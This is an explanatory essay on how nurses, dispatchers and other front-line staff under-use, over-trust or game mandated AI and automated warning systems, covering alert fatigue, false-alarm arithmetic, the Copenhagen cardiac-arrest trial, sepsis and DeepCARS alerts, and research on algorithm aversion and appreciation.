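# How front-line users sideline AI systems they are ordered to use, and what follows for safety

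## The ways a required system goes unused

Hospitals, armies, emergency services and government offices increasingly order staff to use AI systems that the staff had no part in choosing. Such an order is a mandate, whether or not it carries penalties. Front-line users are the nurses, dispatchers, pilots and caseworkers who must follow the mandate and who do the work the system is meant to support. Some ignore the system, some follow it into mistakes they would not have made alone, and some complete the required steps without considering its output. These responses affect safety because a warning system protects nobody if its users have stopped looking at it, and human review adds little protection if the reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen.

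Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, took up the problem decades before modern AI. Their research covered autopilots, alarms and factory controllers, and it produced most of the terms used today.

To help distinguish the terms, suppose a hospital buys an AI deterioration score for one ward. Every hour, the software uses each patient's pulse, blood pressure, blood tests and notes to rate, from 0 to 100, the risk that the patient will collapse within a day. Management orders the nurses to check the score on every round, call a doctor for any patient above 70, and tick a box once they have done so.

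A nurse can defeat this order in several ways. She can leave the screen closed. She can open it only for the patients who already worry her, although the score is most valuable for the patients nobody is worried about. She can work around it by keeping her own paper list and typing in the observations after the round, too late for the score to change anything. She can fake it by entering twenty ticks in one minute at the end of the shift, which researchers call performative use. Or she can sabotage it by entering readings so odd that the scores become ridiculous and management gives up on the product.

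A nurse who reads a score of 80, examines the patient, finds him sitting up and eating lunch, and decides against the call has overridden the system. An override is a decision to act against the system's recommendation, so she had to use the system to make it. A manager who looks only at the records may well mistake which nurse used the system, because the one with twenty ticks has a perfect compliance record and the one who examined her patient shows up as an exception.

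### Trust and reliance

Sometimes these nurses sideline the score because they don't trust it. But whether people use a system often doesn't match whether they trust it, so researchers use separate terms for trust and use.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance means acting on the system's output, a behaviour an observer can see and count. They link the two with a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it, and an operator who trusts the automation and means to use it may lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. A nurse who thinks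 highly of the score may go a whole night without it because the only terminal is at the far end of the corridor and two patients are vomiting.

People also sometimes use systems they don't trust. A nurse who thinks the score is worthless may still call the doctor every time it passes 70, because the order requires it and the ward manager checks. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) published survey comments from pilots, one of whom said, "I use automation but I don't trust it"; another treated it like a student pilot. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered AI systems shallow and bad at mathematics, but relied on them because they had nobody else to ask late at night.

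Recent experiments have measured the gap between how much people say they trust an AI system and how often they follow its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated one unhelpful AI adviser at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, which means that trust scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in that tendency. Some of the rest is noise, since a participant who agrees with the advice may have reached the same answer unaided, and some is probably due to the task. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty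 affect how far people rely on an AI system, without a comparable effect on their trust in it.

The people in these experiments were not under a manager's orders. A mandate puts pressure on users whatever they believe, so the gap between what they believe and what they do is probably wider in a workplace. The hospital cannot learn from a staff survey about trust whether its nurses act on the score, or from a count of ticks whether they believe it.

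### Confidence in the machine and in oneself

A questionnaire about the machine does not measure users' confidence in their own skill, which also affects how much they use it. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators divided the work between automatic and manual control, and rated both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own skill. A fault changed trust gradually, over several trials. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much the operators used the automatic controllers. Lee's later work with Moray put the finding in its usual form, that people with high self-confidence and low trust in the machine tend to take manual control, while people with little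 self-confidence tend to hand control to the machine.

Those much higher percentages measure something different from the 18%. Lee followed the same operators from trial to trial, included their personal biases as a predictor and let them choose freely between manual and automatic control. The 2026 study related people's answers on a trust scale to how often they followed advice.

Two nurses with the same opinion of the score may treat it quite differently because one has spent twenty years spotting sick patients and the other has recently qualified. But seniority alone does not determine how people treat a system. Lee and See describe a comparison in which students were more confident in themselves than pilots were, and the students handed fewer tasks to the automation, though the pilots knew it better. They also report that drivers lost more trust in a vehicle navigation aid when it made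 errors in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can be wrong, too. In another experiment, people were more confident in their own ability than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automation into four categories. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse means that they rely on it too much, and stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse means that they neglect or underuse it. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function, or impose the automation, without due regard for how it affects human performance, so the operator's job becomes whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

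Abuse matters most for mandates because, as Parasuraman and Riley argued, it can promote both misuse and disuse among operators. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold from 70 to 40 so that nobody can accuse it of missing a case, but hires no more doctors. The nurses make a dozen calls a shift, most of them unnecessary, and the doctors start to sound irritated. Within a month, the nurses have stopped opening the screen. An audit would find disuse by nurses, although the cause was a decision made by people who never use the score.

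Lee and See tie misuse and disuse to how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. Trust that matches is calibrated, while too much trust tends to lead to misuse and too little to disuse. Besides matching on average, trust should have resolution, meaning that it changes about as much as the capability does, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to the right function at the right moment. If the score works well for pneumonia but badly in the hours after surgery, when pain and drugs disturb the pulse, a nurse who gives it middling trust for everyone trusts it too little for pneumonia patients and too much for surgical ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people may also trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without ever assessing its advice. The nurse who opens the score only for patients she already worries about is at some risk of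 this.

Distrust tends to last because people leave a distrusted system unused and so see little of what it can do. Lee and See note that this problem is worst for automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, because operators can observe it only by relying on it. A score on a screen is easier to assess, since a sceptical nurse can watch it for a month without acting on it and see how often it was right. That is a fair argument for letting her do so before the order takes effect. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. However, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* warns that lowering trust may lead people to avoid a system entirely, without making them better at judging when to rely on it.

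Automation bias, the opposite failure to disuse, is the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, describe it as favouring information from automated systems over information from other sources. On the ward it could mean calling a doctor over a score that one look at the patient would refute, or not calling one for a patient who is grey and sweating because his score is 12. Nurses always have other tasks, which makes such lapses more likely. In the experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all of its failures. People who had other tasks as well detected fewer, and the same was true of highly experienced pilots.

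Both failures can occur in one workforce. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) observed that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI, described this as a dilemma in an essay for the Modern War Institute. If soldiers distrust a system, the army has paid for something it does not use, but if they trust it, they lose the inclination to second-guess a fallible machine. The choice is less stark if trust can vary from case to case, and resolution and specificity describe that variation.

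### Hard cases

Disuse should mean leaving aside a system that would have helped, compared with what the user would have done without it, and over the general run of patients rather than on one night when the score happened to be right. This follows Lee and See, who speak of failures that occur when people reject the capabilities of automation, which implies that there are capabilities to reject. Their reading is better than one that counts any neglect or underuse as disuse. If the score on this ward does no better than chance, a nurse who ignores it is relying on it exactly as much as she should, yet the broader definition would fault her.

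The word "neglect" doesn't have to imply blame, either. A nurse who watched the score fail for six months, and hasn't heard that engineers repaired it last week, is neglecting a good system for sensible reasons. This differs from algorithm aversion, in which someone rejects an algorithm's advice even though they know, or could know, that it is better than the alternative.

A user who obeys and does worse is not a case of disuse, but it is less clear what to call her. A 1996 accident on the Washington subway, whose trains ran under conventional automatic control rather than AI, shows the difficulty. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes it in *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996). In November 1995 a new policy barred controllers from letting train operators drive by hand except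 in emergencies, and bad weather did not count as one. On the snowy evening of 6 January, trains began to slide past their platforms. One controller said he asked the superintendent several times within half an hour to allow manual driving and was refused each time.

Train T-111 then overran Rockville station. According to the NTSB's letter to the transit authority, *Safety Recommendation* (1996), the lead car had passed beyond the station's track circuit, so the train never received its assigned speed of 59 mph and defaulted to the highest setting, with a limit of 75. It could not stop at the next station, ran about 470 feet past the platform and hit a parked train, killing the operator. Investigators found no defect in the brakes. They blamed management for making automatic operation the standard in all weather without understanding the system's limits, for not letting staff use their own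 judgement, and for failing to enforce a ban on parking trains in the path of arriving ones.

This was abuse by the people who ordered automatic driving, though from the cab it looks like misuse because the automation was running in conditions it could not handle. Parasuraman and Riley define use as voluntary, and neither the operator nor the controller could choose manual driving on his own authority. The NTSB also warned that without routine manual driving, operators would over time be unable to develop and keep the skill and self-confidence they needed whenever the automation was off. If Lee's findings carry over from the pasteurisation plant, these operators would rely on the automation even more.

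Finally, suppose a nurse transfers from another hospital and nobody mentions the score to her, so she neither trusts nor distrusts it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) calls this a recognition error, in which the operator does not realise that both an automated and a manual option exist, and lists it among the causes of disuse. That seems right, because her patients lose the same protection as if she had rejected the score, and a definition based on behaviour has to include her. The definition also has to include the nurse with the twenty ticks, if the score is a good one. The transferred nurse needs a different remedy, since she only needs a colleague to show her the score, and neither penalties nor a more accurate score will help. Large organisations do fail to inform staff in this way. The NTSB found that the Washington subway had no formal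 procedure for making sure that staff received new instructions; managers pinned notices to bulletin boards or left them in mailboxes.

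## False alarms and the decision to ignore a warning

Staff who are familiar with a warning system may still stop responding to it, often because of false alarms. Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, reviewed 50 studies of health workers' views on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Some staff distrusted electronic warnings because of frequent false alerts, the fatigue that followed and low precision. Such complaints can be accurate even when a detector classifies nearly every case correctly, because if the event is rare, most of the alarms can still be false.

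### Why most alarms about rare events are false

A system's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are true. It depends on how common the event is (the base rate), the share of real events that set off the alarm (sensitivity), and the share of non-events that don't (specificity).

The emergency phone line in Copenhagen provides a worked example. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model that listened to calls and alerted the dispatcher when the conversation suggested that someone's heart had stopped. The calls date from 2018 and 2019 and the model is far simpler than current AI, but the arithmetic is the same for any detector. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest, a base rate of about 0.66%. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and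 its specificity 97.4%, which gives roughly these counts:

| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| No alarm | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
| Total | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

Of the 5,310 alarms, 944 are true, or 17.8%. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

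The model gave false alarms on only 2.6% of the calls that weren't cardiac arrests. But there were 151 of those calls for every arrest, so it gave more than four false alarms for each true one. At the same sensitivity, it would have needed a specificity of about 99.4% for half its alarms to be true. If one call in ten had been an arrest, 78% of the same model's alarms would have been true. Because arrests were so rare, only 55.8% of the ones dispatchers suspected were real, even though their specificity was 99.6%. They caught 77.5% of the real arrests, a smaller share than the model did.

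An alarm that is probably false can still carry a lot of information. In Copenhagen, an alarm raised the chance of an arrest about 27-fold. Alarms from a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software, were much less informative. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises an external validation of the model in 38,455 hospital stays, which found a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Those figures imply that about 7% of the patients had sepsis, so an alarm less than doubled the chance. One of the researchers explained in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that a doctor would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Most alarms were false in both places, so they would look much alike to the person answering them, even though only the Epic model was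 a poor detector.

Buyers often can't do this calculation. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, a 2026 review, found that researchers most often reported AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Many models had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.99. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the illness is, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many false alarms its nurses will get. The studies reported positive predictive values and false-alert rates inconsistently.

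### What the Copenhagen dispatchers did with the alerts

Blomberg and colleagues also ran a randomised trial. Whenever the model flagged a call, a computer program decided at random whether the dispatcher would see the alert. The alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen in 2,581 calls and stayed hidden in 2,661. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore it. If they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

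The dispatchers already knew about the alerts when the trial began. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), a review of the same system done with the people who ran the trial, describes four staff meetings with an hour of training each and a month-long pilot, so that most of them would see an alert beforehand.

The researchers excluded false alarms and some other calls, such as those where somebody had already started resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes with or without the alert. If the dispatchers had heeded every alert they saw, they would have caught the 22 arrests they missed and recognised the rest about 20 seconds sooner.

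The trial is weaker evidence against the alerts than it looks. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, based on how far the model had outperformed dispatchers on old recordings. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests, so alerts could have added only 9.5 points even if dispatchers had acted on every one. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on the calls where the alert was hidden. The alerts may therefore have had a modest benefit, though they clearly achieved less than they could have.

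The model could do little to improve recognition because it mostly flagged cardiac arrests that the dispatchers could recognise themselves. They caught 77.5% of all arrests but over 90% of the flagged ones. Zicari and colleagues report that the humans and the model missed the same patients, although the model missed fewer.

### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Whether the dispatchers were unreasonable depends on what a true alarm is worth and what a false one costs. Let p be the chance that the alarm is true, B the benefit of heeding a true alarm, and C the cost of heeding a false one. Heeding brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which rearranges to a simple rule:

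heed if p is greater than C/(B+C)

If responding to a true alarm does nine times as much good as responding to a false one does harm, responding is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being true. On the hospital ward described earlier, a nurse might be right to check on a patient whose score is 80, because that takes two minutes, but also right not to call a doctor on the score alone.

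The 17.8% value for p covers all alerts, including those that made no difference because the dispatcher had already decided to send the full response. With that value, the rule makes the dispatchers seem wrong to ignore alerts, because heeding one is worthwhile as long as recognising an arrest is worth more than about five unnecessary emergency responses. In the two groups together, the model gave 4,283 false alarms, and the dispatcher sent the full response anyway in 2,764 of those calls. An order to obey every alert would have changed the outcome only in the other 1,519 false alarms and in the 54 arrests that dispatchers missed (22 with a visible alert and 32 with a hidden one).

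Only 3.4% of the alerts that would have changed a decision were true. Acting on all of them would have meant about 28 extra full responses for each extra arrest recognised, so B would have to be more than 28 times C to justify this.

The 1,519 extra responses come to about three a day for a region of 1.8 million people, an increase of 2.7% in ambulances dispatched. Recognising an arrest doesn't always save the patient, and Zicari and colleagues put overall survival below 10%. If early resuscitation saved one in ten of the 54 patients, there would be about 280 extra responses for each life saved. That seems worthwhile if crews are available. If they aren't, a false alarm also means that a patient somewhere else waits longer for an ambulance.

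The average also hides differences between calls. A dispatcher may hear the patient talking in the background, but the developers made the model disregard background noise because it caused too many false alarms. For such a call, p is close to zero whatever the screen shows. When dispatchers gave less than the full response to a flagged call, they were right 97% of the time, but that isn't enough if a missed arrest is more than 28 times as bad as a wasted trip.

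Dispatchers almost never saw a consequence when they ignored an alert, and they had little chance to find out how often they were wrong. Copenhagen had about 65 dispatchers, so each saw an average of around 40 alerts in 16 months, some 33 of them false. Only 22 cardiac arrests went unrecognised despite a visible alert, so at least 43 of the dispatchers never missed an arrest after seeing an alert. Ambulance crews also had no structured way of reporting back to dispatchers.

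In the account by Zicari and colleagues, dispatchers who saw an alert were instructed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, not to send vehicles at once. Repeating the two questions takes a few seconds, so a 3.4% chance of an arrest easily justifies it. Declining to send a full response was often defensible, but ignoring an alert completely was not, unless the dispatcher had just asked those questions. Neither paper reports how often dispatchers asked them again.

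No one knows why the alerts had so little effect. Zicari and colleagues suggest possible reasons including distrust, inattention, too many false alarms, and the design of the alert, which dispatchers had helped to create and which may not have felt urgent enough. They also point out that requiring dispatchers to follow the model could be expected to prevent some deaths but would reduce human control over the decision. The service put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, before the trial results were published.

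### Alert fatigue

The rule for heeding an alarm assumes that somebody weighs each one. Alert fatigue, the decline in response to warnings after many false or useless ones, sets in when people stop doing so. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, attributes this decline to a shift from deliberate to quick, habitual judgement as alerts multiply. It cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10.

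Fatigue differs from sensible discounting because it is habitual. A nurse who has learned that most alarms are false may still look harder at one that fits her patient, while a fatigued nurse assumes every alarm is equally unlikely to be true and dismisses the true ones with the rest. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes this as a form of automatism that causes clinicians to overlook true alerts.

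Most of the evidence comes from drug warnings generated by fixed rules rather than AI. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, clinicians in different health systems overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings. One large medical centre averaged 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant.

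A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, though. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that clinicians may override an alert because it is a duplicate, they already know about the exception, or they have made a justified decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 prompts about high blood pressure in kidney patients. The reason they chose most often was that they would repeat the measurement, a sensible response to a surprising reading.

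Alert fatigue doesn't always grow with time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) tracked warnings about painkillers that are a poor choice for patients with certain genetic variants. The override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. It varied far more between departments, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

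A low rate of unanswered alerts can make a warning system look more useful than it is. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System (E-MEWS)* (2025) describes a maternity unit with rule-based warnings where nurses acknowledged more than 99% of 2,643 alerts. For 52% of the alerts, they chose the reply that the doctor already knew and treatment was under way, so those alerts gave them no new information.

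In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses in early 2025 at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, that was introducing AI risk scores, reordered task lists and documentation prompts. Nurses rated how likely they were to override the AI in a series of scenarios, and filled in questionnaires about their work and wellbeing. After adjustment for the other factors, alert fatigue was the strongest correlate of intending to override (standardised coefficient 0.32). The next strongest was moral distress (0.24), the strain of knowing the right thing to do and feeling prevented from doing it. The whole model explained 34% of the variation between nurses.

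Clej and colleagues sorted nurses into three groups using scores for fatigue, distress, workload, sleep, resilience and how safe they felt speaking up, rather than trust in AI. They named the groups afterwards, having found that the most strained nurses also had the strongest intention to override AI. They labelled 32.2% of the nurses resistant to AI, 41.0% balanced and 26.8% over-trusting. The 32.2% are therefore the nurses under most strain, and the figure does not show that a third of nurses reject AI.

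The link with fatigue also comes partly from how the questions were worded. One item on the fatigue scale asked nurses whether they dismissed on-screen alerts without fully reading them, which is close to asking whether they override alerts. The survey measured intention, with no records of what nurses did. Because it was taken at a single time, it can't show whether fatigue leads to overriding or whether nurses who dislike the system find its alerts more tiring. Only 19.7% had received formal orientation or training on any of the tools, so some answers may reflect general attitudes to AI.

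### False alarms and missed events

False alarms and missed events damage trust at different moments. After many false alarms, a nurse expects little to be wrong when the next one sounds, so she answers late or not at all. After a missed event, she no longer assumes that silence means her patients are well. If a patient with a low score of 12 collapses, she may still answer high scores promptly but check the low-scoring patients herself. These checks take time, and they defeat the purpose if management bought the scoring system to reduce rounds, but they protect her patients better than ignoring the alarms would.

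False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. By the counts above, the Copenhagen model gave 26 false alarms for every arrest it missed. A false alarm interrupts the user, who often learns within minutes that it was false. When the model misses an arrest, nothing appears on the screen, and a dispatcher who recognises the arrest herself may never realise that the model didn't. Users will therefore tend to judge a system by its false alarms, even when its misses do more harm.

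A missing alert can also mislead a dispatcher. The Copenhagen system never displayed a message ruling out cardiac arrest, but Zicari and colleagues considered the risk that a dispatcher might drop a correct suspicion because the system had not confirmed it. They observed that this would harm the patient as much as ignoring a true alert.

Unless developers improve the model itself, they can reduce false alarms only by accepting more missed cases, or the reverse. A developer interviewed for *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2025) explained that a system tuned so that its alarms are probably correct will leave some cases undiagnosed. The Copenhagen team favoured sensitivity because they thought a missed cardiac arrest far worse than a false alarm, though they tried to keep false alarms from undermining the system's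 credibility.

If each false alarm makes staff a little less likely to answer the next one, then C in the rule for heeding alarms includes part of the harm from true alarms that they later ignore. A developer who counts only the wasted trip will set the threshold too low. The people who bear C are also often different from those who gain B. A nurse who calls a doctor unnecessarily has to deal with the doctor's irritation, while the benefit of a justified call goes to the patient.

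### How often hospital staff act on AI alerts

Hospitals report very different response rates to AI alerts, partly because they count different things. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives the lowest figure, reporting that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. The system appears to be Yale's, because AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* gives the same percentage for Yale, where the model produced over 140,000 alerts in ten months, or about 460 a day. A nurse who examines a patient without clicking on the alert counts as not having acknowledged it. AgileMD, which supplies a competing product called eCART, reports that Yale nurses completed the required checks for more than 90% of the patients eCART flagged. Yale also monitored whether nurses completed these checks, so it is hard to know how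 much of the improvement came from better alerts.

Another hospital, at the University of Michigan, had already paused the Epic alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, because nurses reported too many alerts and growing fatigue, according to EHRIntelligence. AI-based scores did not always produce fewer false alarms than older methods. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared six scores for detecting deteriorating patients. The AI-based eCART did best, but NEWS, which a nurse can work out without a computer, outperformed the other two AI scores.

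How an alert appears also affects whether clinicians act on it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 596 patient visits in which a model flagged patients who might be at risk of suicide. Alerts that interrupted the clinician led to far more decisions to screen than alerts shown passively in the record. Even so, clinicians documented a risk assessment in only 22% of the visits with interrupting alerts, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier.

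Two Korean hospitals used the same AI software, DeepCARS, which estimates the risk of cardiac arrest from routine vital signs. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,906 admissions in 2023 that triggered an alert at one of them, Inha University Hospital. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 48.4% of these admissions. Of those patients, 1.06% later had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the others.

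The researchers grouped patients by whether staff chose to act on the alerts instead of assigning them at random, so the comparison does not establish that ignoring the alerts doubled the risk. A patient who collapsed before anyone could respond may also have been counted in the group without action, which would make inaction look worse than it was. "Ignored" is too strong a word for that group, because on weekdays a specialist team reviewed patients who triggered alerts. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software.

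In *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025) studied 830 patients with high DeepCARS scores at Pusan National University Hospital during a national shortage of doctors. Doctors intervened for 58.9% of them and only observed the rest. The observed patients died far less often than those who received an intervention, at 1.8% against 38.2% in the main results. The abstract gives different figures, 9.7% against 34.8%. Jang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that doctors were good at telling serious alerts from harmless ones, using information the software didn't have, such as frailty and dementia.

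The doctors were probably good at judging which alerts needed action, but the figures exaggerate how good, because "intervention" included formal decisions to forgo life support, and 65.5% of the patients with such a decision died. Inha's doctors took no further action on about half the alerts, and Pusan's on about two-fifths. We can't tell from the response rates alone whether either group was neglecting patients or sparing them pointless treatment.

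Randomised trials give clearer evidence, and their results don't always match Copenhagen's. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes one in a Thai emergency department that compared AI sepsis alerts with usual care. With the alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without them. Staff there had a specific treatment to start and considerable room to improve, whereas the Copenhagen dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the cardiac arrests the model flagged.

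## Algorithm aversion and how it differs from justified doubt

A dispatcher who discounts an alarm that is usually false has good statistical grounds for doing so. A user shows algorithm aversion when she rejects an algorithm's advice even though she knows, or could find out, that it is better than the alternative, whether that is her own judgement or another person's. As with disuse, "better" refers to results over many cases.

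Justified doubt is distrust that fits the evidence a user has. If the hospital tells its nurses nothing about how accurate the deterioration score is, they have good reason to doubt it, even if it later proves excellent. Suppose the hospital then shows them six months of results in which the score found more deteriorating patients than the nurses did and raised fewer false alarms. A nurse who understands those results and still goes by her own impression alone is showing algorithm aversion. Many researchers use the term more loosely, for any preference for a human over a machine or any refusal of advice that happened to be correct, and both uses include people whose doubts are reasonable.

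### What happens after people see an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested one cause of it in five experiments with 2,367 participants. The algorithms were statistical models far simpler than modern AI.

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. The researchers told them that thoughtful analysts had built a model to make the same predictions from the same facts. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the true result after each. Another saw the model's 15 predictions and the true results, a third saw the model's predictions alongside their own, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether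 the model's predictions or their own would decide their bonus in ten more rounds, which paid $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who hadn't. The same happened in two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, that asked them to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. It happened again when 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant, rather than between the model and themselves. Yet the model was more accurate every time. Human predictions had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the admissions task, and 90% to 97% more in the airline task.

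Seeing the model outperform a human did not remove people's aversion to it. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's results and a human's, and for 610 of them the model did better. In three of the four experiments that had a comparison group, even those who saw the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, the smaller airline experiment, the difference could have been chance (P = .11). The effect was sometimes modest. In the larger airline experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

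Some of the lost confidence was justified. In that larger experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. People who had seen the model's results expected about 15, which was still too high but closer. Their doubt went too far when they had to choose between the model and themselves. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own expected the model to miss by 6.5 ranks on average and themselves by 8.3, yet they were less willing to bet on the model than people who had not seen its results.

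Participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. At work, that would be a fair reason to forgive a colleague's error more readily than a formula's, since a formula will repeat its error until somebody changes it. But nobody received feedback during the paid rounds, so the human forecasters could not learn from their mistakes in those rounds.

Self-confidence explains part of the result. In one experiment, all 206 participants saw both sets of practice results, and the researchers gave some of them an easier target, paying them for predictions within 20 percentiles of the truth. This group chose the model less often than the others. They rated the model about the same but themselves higher. Self-confidence can't be the whole explanation, because people also turned away from the model when the alternative was a stranger's predictions.

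### When people prefer the algorithm

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite preference. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound short of the truth. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. They then measured how far each person moved:

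weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first estimates 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and revises to 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The pattern held for predicting pop chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and even for predicting whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to forecast the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

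The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants knew nothing about how well the algorithm performed, and neither did Dietvorst's control groups, who chose the model at least as readily as the human. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing participants any results, 88% chose the model over another person and 66% chose it over themselves. People seem to favour algorithms until they see them make errors. Front-line users have usually seen errors, since anyone who works with a system for a month will see it fail. However, Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which participants still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err.

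People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little. In another experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's guesses, while the human advice came from one person picked at random. Participants would have been most accurate if they had simply adopted the algorithm's figure. They gave it a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the single person's guess.

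### Which tasks and conditions produce aversion

The most detailed attempt to reconcile such results is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

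The meta-analysis measures preferences in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the responses. People preferred AI by 0.27 where both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 elsewhere. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.50 means that a randomly chosen response to the human is more favourable than one to the AI about 64% of the time. With the d of 0.27, the response to the AI is more favourable about 58% of the time.

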